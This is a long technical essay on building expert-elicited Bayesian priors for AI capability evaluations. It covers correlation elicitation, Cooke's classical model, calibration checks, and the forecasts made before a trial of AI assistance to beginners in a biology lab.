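Assuming independence isn't cautious either, because it makes the expert look less certain about the tools but more certain about the model's general level. The average of the two log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.63 if the judgements are independent and 0.84 if they correlate at 0.8. On a dangerous-capability test, false certainty about the general level could be the more serious error.

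### Asking about the correlation

Most people cannot state the correlation between two of their own judgements, but they can say how new information would change those judgements. Joseph Kadane and colleagues used this idea in 1980 for ordinary linear regression. Their expert first gave quantiles at each design point, then imagined some results and revised the medians and quartiles. The method requires many questions, and revising a whole interval after imagining results is harder than stating the original one.

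Hosack's version asks only for new medians. The facilitator could tell the expert: "Suppose you learn that the long-run pass rate with basic tools is 31%. What is your median for full tools now?" On the log-odds scale, the expert's median should move from m₂ to

m₂ + ρ(s₂/s₁)(η̂₁ − m₁),

where η̂₁ is the log-odds of the imagined 31%. The only unknown is ρ. If the expert stays at 40%, ρ is 0, and an answer of about 52% gives a ρ of about 0.8. An answer of 46% gives 0.42, which puts the chance that better tools lower the pass rate at 15%. Six percentage points in the answer to one rather unnatural question therefore change that chance almost fourfold.

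The software can reject any answer outside 27% to 55%, because it would contradict the expert's earlier judgements. The imagined 31% was the upper quartile for basic tools, so even a perfect correlation would raise the median for full tools only to the upper quartile for full tools, 55%.

With more design points, the expert is told an imaginary rate at the first and gives new medians for all the others, then is also told a rate at the second and revises the rest, and so on. The expert never has to disregard an imaginary rate given earlier. Hosack combines the answers with a canonical vine copula, which builds a full set of correlations from simpler ones that each hold the earlier design points fixed. This guarantees that the final covariance matrix is mathematically possible.

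The number of questions grows quickly. A regression with 5 coefficients needs 5 intervals and 10 revised medians, and one with 10 coefficients needs 10 intervals and 45 revised medians. The facilitator can stop early and treat the remaining relationships as independent. Hosack tested how much information this loses with an expert on seagrass in an Australian bay, who predicted how much of the seabed it would cover at different levels of nitrogen and suspended solids. Leaving out all the revised medians lost a substantial amount of information by a standard scale, while stopping after the first, second or third round brought the loss down to around the threshold for "substantial". That is encouraging for anyone short of time, but the test only measured how closely the shorter versions matched the expert's full set of answers, which could themselves have been wrong.

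### What the prior does to a small evaluation

Suppose the model then passes 2 of 10 attempts with basic tools and 3 of 10 with full tools. Taken alone, these results give a tools coefficient of 0.54. The table compares the two elicited priors with a simple default of Normal(0, 1) for both β₀ and β₁. The last column is approximate.

| Prior | Chance that full tools hurt, before the run | Most probable coefficient after the run | Chance that full tools hurt, after the run |
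|---|---|---|---|
| Default, basic tools as baseline | 50% | 0.03 | 50% |
| Default, full tools as baseline | 50% | 0.43 | 25% |
| Elicited, independent | 22% | 0.70 | 20% |
| Elicited, correlation 0.8 | 4% | 0.88 | 4% |

The first two rows use the same data and the same default, and differ only in which toolkit the analyst coded as 0. With basic tools as the baseline, the prior on β₀ pulls their low pass rate up towards 50%, so the estimated difference between the toolkits almost disappears. AISI's examples mostly avoid this problem because they give each model or domain its own term instead of measuring it against a baseline. A conditional means prior also avoids it, because the expert judges pass rates without seeing the coding.

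The elicited priors have a different weakness. Twenty attempts hardly change the probability that full tools hurt performance, so the conclusion mostly reflects the expert's opinion, including their answer to the hypothetical question. An evaluator who reported "a 96% probability that better tools help" would need to add that the expert gave the same probability before the run.

### Problems that the algebra leaves

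The formula's result reflects everything the expert assumed when answering. If the expert assumed that the better tools came with ten times as many tokens, as the developer's employee did in the Model X session, the 0.98 combines the effects of tools and budget. The regression would attribute all of it to the tools, and no calculation can detect this error from the two answers alone.

Asking an expert to judge more design points than there are coefficients can reveal some problems. In their review *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) recommend this because people's answers are imprecise and a compromise between several may represent their knowledge better. Suppose the regression has an intercept, a tools effect and a budget effect. The expert's medians are 20% for basic tools with a small budget, 40% for full tools with a small budget, and 30% for basic tools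 with a large budget. If the two effects add on the log-odds scale, the pass rate for full tools with a large budget should be 53%, but the expert says 75%.

X now has four rows and three columns, so it has no inverse. Hosack's general formula finds the closest fit, giving more weight to the answers the expert is surer of:

mean of β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹m.

If the four answers are independent and the expert is equally sure of each, the fitted rates are 16%, 46%, 35% and 70%, none of which matches what the expert said. The expert may believe that good tools help more when the budget is large, in which case adding an interaction coefficient to the regression is better than accepting these compromise rates.

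The compromise can also create false confidence. With three independent answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.88, the tools coefficient has a standard deviation of 1.25. Adding a fourth answer reduces this to 0.88 because the calculation treats the answer as new data, even though the expert has learned nothing new. Asking the expert how the answers are correlated helps, because answers that rest on the same knowledge then get less weight.

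On GAIA, AISI found that models usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all. A mixed model handles this by giving each task its own difficulty, but its coefficients then describe a task of typical difficulty, while the expert predicted an average over all the tasks. If the expert predicted 20% without tools and 40% with them, an analyst might enter these figures as the pass rates for a typical task. When task difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the averages over all the tasks would then be 30% and 44%, and the expected benefit of the tools would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14.

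AISI recommends a beta-binomial model for agent tests, in which each task's pass rate comes from a beta distribution. If the statistical model has no other task terms, the mean of that distribution is the average pass rate, and the analyst can use the expert's prediction of that average as the prior without converting it. AISI's own GAIA model has a separate task term, so the prediction would still need adjusting there. The analyst also needs to know how much pass rates differ between tasks. The expert could help by predicting how many of the 40 tasks the AI model will never pass.

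**Rates near 0 or 1.** A rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% gives the same coefficient as a rise from 10% to 53%. An expert might have a sensible opinion about the second, but few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. A predicted rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds. The elicitor can instead ask about easier tasks, where pass rates are moderate, and let the regression extend the effect to harder ones, though the effect may not hold there.

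A bell curve may also have the wrong shape. For a long cyber attack, an expert might think that the model either lacks a crucial skill and will always fail, or has it and will usually succeed. A prior that matches this belief has two peaks, which a median and two quartiles would not show. Hosack mentions the multivariate t distribution as an alternative that allows more extreme coefficients, but it still has only one peak.

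### Fitting the prior by simulation

Simulation can deal with models that are too complicated for the algebra. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, describe a Python package that searches for a prior in five steps:

1. The analyst chooses a regression model and a family of priors, with a starting guess at the prior's settings.
2. The computer draws coefficients from that prior and simulates results at each design point.
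3. It calculates the same quantities that the expert gave, such as the median and quartiles.
4. It measures the mismatch between the two sets of numbers.
5. It adjusts the prior's settings to reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process until the improvement stops.

The analyst can use a mixed model or a beta-binomial model without deriving new formulas. The package includes an example for counts of passes, which has to replace the whole numbers with a smooth approximation so that the software can calculate which way to adjust the settings.

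Bockting and Bürkner warn that many different priors usually fit the same answers, so a close match does not show that the computer has found the expert's prior. In the tools example, correlations of 0 and 0.8 reproduce the expert's medians and quartiles equally well but imply a 22% and a 4% chance of harm, respectively. Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search several times from different starting points and showing the expert the results. If some of the priors look wrong to the expert, the analyst needs to ask more questions. If they all look plausible, the analyst can pick one or average them.

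Hartmann and colleagues' earlier method treats the expert's probabilities as noisy measurements and reports how well the fitted prior reproduces them. They also built it into an extension of the SHELF software, so a facilitator could use familiar screens to ask about results instead of parameters. Their simulations suggest that pass/fail outcomes require many questions. The simulated experts gave only the probability of a pass at each design point, and the method needed about 15 design points to accurately recover priors for up to five or six coefficients. A single probability does not show how sure the expert is, since a confident expert and a hesitant one can both say 20%, so the method has to infer the uncertainty from the pattern of answers across design points.

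Asking about the next few results has a related drawback, which is that chance variation in individual results can hide the expert's own uncertainty. Cooney and White (2023) illustrate this with lifetimes in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*. The expert names two times that divide an object's possible lifetime into three equally likely parts. With a median lifetime of 100 days, the paper's formula gives 58 and 162 days for a prior worth 10 observations, and 58 and 159 days for one worth 100. Individual lifetimes vary so much by chance that the expert's uncertainty barely affects these times, and no expert could reliably make such a fine distinction. This is another reason to ask for the long-run pass rate.

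Cooney and White propose keeping a simple starting prior and adding a penalty for coefficients whose predictions lie far from the expert's opinion. This takes about one extra line of code in common Bayesian software. It could suit an expert who has a view about the full tools but none about the basic ones, since the starting prior would stand in for the missing view. But the starting prior also influences the result, and Cooney and White show that a uniform prior on one version of a parameter is not uniform on another.

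Mikkola and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks practical tools for most models and that scaling Kadane's method to hundreds of features is "out of question". AISI's GAIA model has a term for each of 165 tasks, too many for experts to supply every prior. They could instead supply priors for the two or three coefficients that a decision depends on, such as the effect of better tools. The analyst would keep the default priors for the rest and use a prior predictive check to see whether the combination makes sense.

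## Calibration checks and what experiments say about them

An expert can study a prior, agree that it makes sense, and still be badly wrong about the AI model. A well-specified prior has to meet four conditions:

1. It states what the expert really believes.
2. It is calibrated, so that 90% intervals from the same source contain the truth nine times in ten.
3. It sits in an adequate statistical model.
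4. It comes from someone who does not control the result.

Analysts have five checks to choose from, and each lets some errors through.

| Check | When | Condition it tests | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the fitted curve | During the session | Real belief | A sincere expert who is wrong |
| Simulated results (prior predictive check) | Before the run | Real belief, adequate model | A sincere expert who is wrong |
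| Seed questions | Before the run | Calibration | An expert who is good only on familiar questions |
| Prior–data conflict | After the run | Belief, calibration and model together | A prior too vague to conflict with anything |
| Interval coverage | After many runs | Calibration | Answers that always lean the same way |

No check tests the fourth condition. An expert who also sets the token budget can make their own prediction come true and would then do well on every line of the table.

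Standard SHELF includes the first check and allows the second. It does not score experts on seed questions, which are central to a rival method, Cooke's classical model.

### Feedback and simulated results

SHELF's facilitator reads back figures that the fitted curve implies, such as the 5th percentile. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe a more demanding version of this check, which they used to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Their software calculated the share of patients whom the current test would miss at first but detect six months later, a figure the experts had not judged directly. If it looked wrong, the software showed the experts which of their answers to change. The software also drew 100 imaginary patients, coloured by their test results.

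Evaluators could do the same with hypothetical scores on a safety evaluation. In the earlier tools example, an expert gave a median pass rate of 40% with full tools and quartiles of 27% and 55%. If the evaluation has 20 equally hard tasks, these answers imply about a one in seven chance that the model solves three or fewer and about a one in eleven chance that it solves 15 or more. If the expert thinks a score of 15 could not happen, the prior is too wide and should be narrower.

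Simulated results can also expose a bad statistical model. If the expert expects the AI model to solve the same tasks every time, but each simulation gives a different set of solved tasks, the analyst has left out differences in task difficulty.

Hartmann and colleagues scored how well fitted priors matched the probabilities that students had stated, with higher scores meaning a better match. One student's prior scored 6.9 with questions about height and 1.2 with questions about parameters. But a perfect score would only show that the prior accurately reflected the student's opinions.

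### Cooke's classical model

To check whether experts' opinions are any good, an analyst needs seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model around these questions in the 1980s. Experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each seed question and each question of interest. The analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and gives the better performers more weight in the final distribution.

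The first score measures calibration. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. With n seed questions, expected shares pᵢ and observed shares sᵢ, the analyst calculates

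2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose two fictional experts answer ten seed questions about pass rates.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
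|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Confident expert | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.006 |

The second score measures information, since an expert who always answers "somewhere between 0 and 100%" is never wrong and never useful. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range that lies in each of the four intervals. Suppose the cautious expert typically answers 10%, 40% and 80%, and the confident expert 30%, 40% and 50%. On a range from 0 to 100%, their information scores are 0.13 and 1.15.

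The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and rescales the products so they add up to 1. The cautious expert gets 93% of the weight and the confident expert 7%, although the confident expert's answers carry almost nine times as much information. Cooke designed the scores so that calibration has the most influence on the weights and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated. The full method also drops everyone below a calibration cut-off, which could exclude the confident expert. The analyst usually sets the cut-off wherever the combined distribution scores best.

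### How often experts are overconfident

Overconfidence is common among experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies in which 530 experts, chosen for their knowledge of subjects such as ice sheets and food poisoning, answered seed questions from their own fields. About three quarters of them would fail a calibration test at the 5% level, which only about one in twenty perfectly calibrated experts would fail. Nane and Cooke plotted 6,761 forecasts from the same studies and found that the true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions. Most of the experts gave intervals that were too narrow.

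Combining experts' judgments can help, but averaging their percentiles makes overconfidence worse. In the fictional Model X panel, the penetration tester gave quartiles of 8% and 22%, and the developer's employee gave 42% and 58%. Averaging these gives quartiles of 25% and 40%, which puts a 50% probability on a range that each expert had given less than 25%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averages of this kind failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead keeps the disagreement visible, because the combined distribution covers both opinions.

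Asking experts only for their best guesses is quicker, but the errors in such guesses appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*. Simulations show that the average of such guesses may never settle on a stable value, however many experts are included. This is less of a problem for pass rates, because no guess can be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, but it would apply to a question about the cost of a successful attack.

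### Whether performance weights help

Any weighting scheme looks good on the questions used to set its weights. Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions in each of 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to calculate the weights and the other 20% to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by the product of the calibration and information scores. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be 0.1%. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

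The gain from performance weights came from narrower distributions. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on unseen questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In Colson and Cooke's studies, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which is equivalent to halving the width of a 90% interval. For many purposes, the narrower distributions justify the lower calibration score. On a dangerous-capability test, however, an evaluator might reasonably prefer the wider distribution, because a narrow prior in the wrong place can hide a bad result.

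Critics of the classical model have also questioned the size of the gain. Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008, leaving out one seed question at a time, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining nine tosses, and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads. The analyst then tests that forecast on the omitted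 tail. Leaving out a head instead lowers the forecast to 32% heads, so every forecast favors the wrong side. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual results a probability about 90 times lower than a constant 50% forecast does.

This complaint about the test is fair. Over ten new tosses, half of them heads, a forecast of 68% would do only about twice as badly as one of 50%. But the example also shows how much a single seed question can change the weights. Cooke and colleagues found similar sensitivity in an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When they left out three questions at a time, eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight received no weight in some versions and all of it in others.

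Another objection is that classical studies use too few seed questions. Most use about ten, but Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Defenders answer that real differences between experts are much larger, and in Colson and Cooke's studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the difference between experts, because the score is a probability that falls steeply after a few misses. In the example above, four answers above the 95th percentile reduced it to 0.006. Nane and Cooke accept that the chi-squared approximation is poor with few questions and that the method can detect only large differences.

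Some experts are better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences were just noise by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, when chance would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and an organiser cannot tell in advance whether a new panel will be one of those.

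### SHELF against the classical model

Experiments that compare whole elicitation methods are rare. Mikkola and colleagues point out that they require enough senior experts to average out individual differences, and that these experts must carry out complicated tasks in unfamiliar systems. SHELF's reading list includes one direct comparison with the classical model, the motor neurone study.

Williams and colleagues had three consultants answer ten seed questions individually. The consultants later discussed the same questions in a SHELF meeting and agreed on a group distribution for each. For the classical model, the analysts set the weights using nine questions and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each question had been left out once.

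| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model gave the most accurate medians, and SHELF had the best scores for the whole distribution. But SHELF had an advantage, because its group had already seen the questions and now had a facilitator to explain them. Its distributions were also narrower than the others, which Williams and colleagues say could reflect either shared knowledge or overconfidence. The study shows that SHELF can compete with the classical model, but with three experts and ten questions it is too small to show that SHELF is better.

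The most useful result for AI evaluators is that the classical model gave no weight to the worst-performing of three experts, but would have given that expert 45%, more than either colleague, without four of the questions. Those four asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and the expert's answers were far from the others', possibly because the scale was unfamiliar. When the three experts discussed the questions in the SHELF meeting, their views moved closer together. Scores alone don't distinguish a misread question from poor judgement, so it makes sense to discuss the wording before scoring.

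### Prior–data conflict

Once the evaluation has run, the analyst can check for prior–data conflict. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes an R package that does this for clinical trials. By default it approximates both the prior and the data with bell curves and calculates

z = (observed rate − prior mean) / √(prior SD² + standard error²).

It derives a p-value from z, which is the probability of a result at least this far from the prior mean if the prior is right. The Model X panel's Beta(3, 6) prior had a mean of 33%, and the model then passed 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%. The p-value is 0.20, well above Penn's default threshold of 0.05, so the software would not report a conflict.

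The package prints four other diagnostics. One converts the p-value into bits, so a 9% chance becomes about 3.5 bits, as surprising as three or four heads in a row. Penn warns that all five diagnostics depend on the same distance between the prior and the data and are "not five independent pieces of evidence", so an evaluator who reported that several agreed would be counting the same evidence several times. The overlap is even closer in the published example, which compares 18 passes in 40 with a prior that has a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The "surprise index" should be 1.0 by Penn's definition, but the printed value is 0.786, the same as z.

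For safety evaluations, the analyst should use the package's exact option, which uses the beta-binomial distribution, because the bell curve is least reliable near 0 and 100%. Penn has not yet measured how often the diagnostics raise false alarms.

A single run seldom shows whether an expert is well calibrated. Suppose the model in the tools example solves 15 of the 20 tasks. That is far above the expert's median of 40%, but the prior gave a 9% chance to a result at least this high. A perfectly calibrated expert who gave similar priors for ten unrelated evaluations would have about a 60% chance of at least one such surprise. Only a confident prior can fail decisively in one run, as the doubtful expert's Beta(2, 18) would have done on Zero Energy. No score can count against a uniform prior, because it makes every score equally likely.

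A conflict also doesn't show which condition the prior failed to meet. The expert may have been overconfident or pictured a different token budget, or the problem may be a regression that treated all tasks as equally hard. The written record of the session is the best place to look for the cause. Some analysts prepare for a conflict by mixing a vague component into the prior, as drug developers do.

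### Coverage over many runs

Over a series of runs, the analyst can count how many results fall inside the expert's 90% intervals. If the expert is calibrated and the runs are independent, 20 intervals should contain about 18 results, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An organiser might distrust anyone who gets 15 or fewer. A calibrated expert would fail this test only 4% of the time, but an expert whose intervals contain the result 70% of the time would still pass it 24% of the time.

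Evaluations of one new AI model are not independent. If the model is much more capable than the panel expected, its scores will be higher than forecast on hacking, coding and biology tasks at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between misses, 20 intervals give about as much information about an expert's calibration as four independent ones. Twenty results from a single model release could therefore make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

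The classical studies suggest that experts also tend to err in the same direction on a given question. In the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This measure understates how much experts differ, because it detects those who lean high or low but misses those whose intervals are too narrow on both sides. Even so, when one expert's answer to a question was too low, the others' answers usually were too, and reweighting the experts cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares.

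Counting how many results fall inside an expert's intervals also ignores whether the expert guessed too high or too low. If ten results all fall inside the expert's 90% intervals but above the expert's medians, coverage is perfect even though the expert underestimated the models every time. Cooke's calibration score would be 0.001, because half of the results should have been below the medians. Nane and Cooke also test a newer score, which combines experts about as well as the classical one but cannot detect this kind of bias. This is a serious weakness for dangerous-capability tests, where guessing low is the worse error.

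### Fair seed questions for AI evaluations

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend seed questions from the same field as the real ones, preferably about results that do not exist yet. Past results are acceptable if the experts don't know them. The seed questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones, the dossier must not contain the answers, and anyone who helps write the questions cannot join the panel.

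Held-out tasks come closest to this ideal. The testers could run the new model on some tasks of the same kind and withhold the scores until the experts have answered. But all of these scores depend on the same model, so the experts' errors would be correlated. Hard tasks are also too scarce to use many of them for testing experts. Once revealed, the scores are direct evidence about the new model, so the analyst should use them, and they may be more informative than the expert's opinion.

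Older models are easier to ask about, and there are plenty of them, but a well-informed panel has already read their results. Anyone who follows AISI's work knows that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a question about that would test what the experts had read rather than their judgement. The organisers could avoid this by running older models under new conditions, such as an unusual token budget.

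Unpublished runs held by evaluators and developers also work well as seed questions, as long as nobody on the panel has seen the results. A developer's employee may know the company's internal results and would then earn a high score, and a large weight, for remembering them. Such a panellist should answer questions about other companies' models. A reasonable set would have 15 or 20 questions spread over several models from different companies, so that one surprising release could not decide everyone's score. That is a lot for a group to discuss, although Williams and colleagues' panel managed ten seed questions as well as the five quantities needed for the trial.

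AI seed questions are also complicated by the fact that a score from a few attempts is only a rough measure of the long-run pass rate. Suppose an expert knows that the true rate is 30% and gives an interval of 25% to 35%. If the seed result comes from ten attempts, it falls inside that interval only when exactly three pass, which happens 27% of the time. Cooke's formula would therefore rate this expert as highly overconfident. With 400 attempts, the result would fall inside the interval 97% of the time. At AISI's prices for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, 400 attempts would cost about $34,000 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and less than $500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The alternative is to widen each expert's interval before scoring it, to allow for chance variation in the seed result.

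Experts who score well on seed questions about pass rates may not do well on other kinds of question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Setting a prior for a regression coefficient takes both skills, because the prior's width depends on the answer to a hypothetical question about correlation. The organisers would need separate seed questions to test judgements of dependence. For example, they could tell the experts an older model's score with basic tools and ask for its score with full tools.

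Using seed questions also assumes that the future will resemble the past. An evaluator could have had an excellent record on every model up to GPT-5.6 Sol and still have been unprepared for GPT-6 Astra.

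## Forecasts made before randomised trials of AI assistance

Two randomised trials come closest to a real test of an elicited prior, because the organisers asked experts to predict the results while the trials were still running. One trial tested whether AI models help beginners in a biology laboratory, which bears directly on safety, and the other tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. The experts estimated how much difference one change in conditions would make, which is what a regression coefficient describes, but neither trial measured an AI model's own pass rate.

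### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran its trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

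In August, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and virologists. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups.

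| | Success with internet only | Success with AI models too | Odds ratio | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.9 | 1.07 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, and greatly overestimated how much the models would help them. Only five people succeeded with the internet alone, and four succeeded with the models.

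The trial's planners made the same mistake. They had chosen the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. With so few successes in the internet group, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was about 36%, according to Hong and colleagues. The superforecasters had predicted little more than a doubling, so the trial would probably have missed the effect they predicted even if it had been real. To meet the planners' 90% target, a trial designed around the superforecasters' figures would have needed about 280 people in each group instead of 75. The survey came after recruitment, so the planners could not have used those figures.

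### Were the superforecasters really better?

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately. The groups were small, though. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters many times to test how much the ranking depended on who took part, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the resamples. None of their t-tests between groups reached the usual 5% threshold. The closest (p = 0.065) compared the virologists' forecasts for the group with models (median 40%) with everyone else's (median 20%). A t-test compares means, so a few extreme answers can keep it from detecting a large difference between medians. This may be why comparing the superforecasters' forecasts for the internet group (median 8%) with the other experts' (median 20%) gave a p-value of 0.727.

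The forecasters gave quantiles as well as best guesses, so Parry and colleagues could score whole distributions. A standard scoring rule penalises each quantile according to its distance from the result, and more heavily if the result falls on the side the expert thought unlikely. Suppose an expert's 10th percentile for the group with models was 10% and the 90th percentile was 50%. The result was 5.2%. The 10th percentile is only 4.8 points too high, but this is multiplied by 0.9, giving a penalty of 4.3. The 90th percentile is 44.8 points too high, but this is multiplied by 0.1, giving a penalty of 4.5. An expert can therefore be penalised as much for being slightly too sure as for allowing for a wide range of results.

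Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters with the highest total scores on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the groups had been equally good, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that no virologist made the top 15. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the t-tests provide. But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so anyone pessimistic about beginners in laboratories would have done well on most of them, even without general forecasting skill.

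The ranking also can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, and a coverage count over 12 results from one laboratory would say little.

### From success rates to a coefficient

As in the earlier tools example, the intercept is the log-odds for the baseline group. The median forecast for participants with the internet alone was 12%, which gives an intercept of −1.99. The median forecast for those with models was 27%, which gives log-odds of −0.99. The coefficient is the difference, 1.00.

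The virologists had the largest error on the intercept, at 1.8, and the smallest on the coefficient, at 0.7. The superforecasters missed the intercept by only 0.2 but the coefficient by 1.0. On the log-odds scale, a panel chosen for its accuracy on pass rates would therefore have given a worse prior for the effect of the models. The superforecasters were closer on that effect in percentage points, because they expected a rise of 8 points and the virologists expected a rise of 10, while the measured change was a fall of 1.4.

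It may also depend on how the medians were combined. The difference between two group medians may not equal the median of the differences between each expert's two forecasts. Suppose three experts forecast the success rates as follows.

| Expert | Internet only | With AI models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Third | 40% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Median of the column | 10% | 40% | 2.1 |

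The medians of the two rates imply an odds ratio of 6.0, but the typical expert expected 2.1. The virologists' true median could lie well above or below 1.6. To build a prior for the coefficient, an analyst would have to convert each expert's pair of forecasts separately and know how the two judgements were correlated.

The observed coefficient is also too imprecise to show that the forecasters were wrong about it, although the trial did show that they were wrong about the success rates. With nine successes in all, the usual approximation gives the odds ratio a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which contains every forecast in the first table.

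To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted Bayesian regressions to all five laboratory tasks at once. Their preferred regression gives each participant a skill level and uses the results on each task to refine the estimates for the others, much as AISI's package does with related benchmarks. It has weakly informative priors, which only rule out absurd values, and does not use the forecasts. It estimates that the AI models multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that they helped at all. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These estimates favour the AI models, unlike the raw result, because people with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis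 after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 40 to 30, or 1.33, almost exactly the model's estimate for the core tasks. The match is probably luck, because the interval around that estimate is so wide. The ratio for all forecasters, 2.25, is just inside that interval.

### If the forecasts had been the prior

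An analyst could have used the forecasts as priors by turning each median into a beta distribution with the weight of 20 participants and treating the two groups as independent. The table shows what the analyst would have concluded after the trial.

| Prior | Estimated success, internet only | Estimated success, with models | Probability that models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.7% | 6.3% | 36% |
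| All forecasters | 7.7% | 9.7% | 69% |
| Superforecasters | 6.9% | 7.4% | 56% |
| Virologists | 11.5% | 12.4% | 58% |

Even at this modest weight, the forecasts change the answer from "probably not" to "probably". It is hard to say whether that is an improvement. The pooled model also suggests that the AI models probably helped, but its result is based on extra data rather than on an expectation that the trial had just undermined, as the forecasters' priors are.

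A check for prior–data conflict would have caught some of this. Under the prior from all forecasters, the probability of five or fewer successes among the 76 people without models was about 32%, which is unremarkable, but the probability of four or fewer among the 77 people with models was 0.8%. The analyst would have learned that the forecasters had misjudged how well people would do with AI, and could have widened the prior for that group or reported the results without it.

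### The second survey

Three months after the first survey, the institute told the forecasters the results and showed them each other's predictions. Sixty-five of the original 77 answered again. If Active Site repeated the trial, they now expected a success rate with AI models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%.

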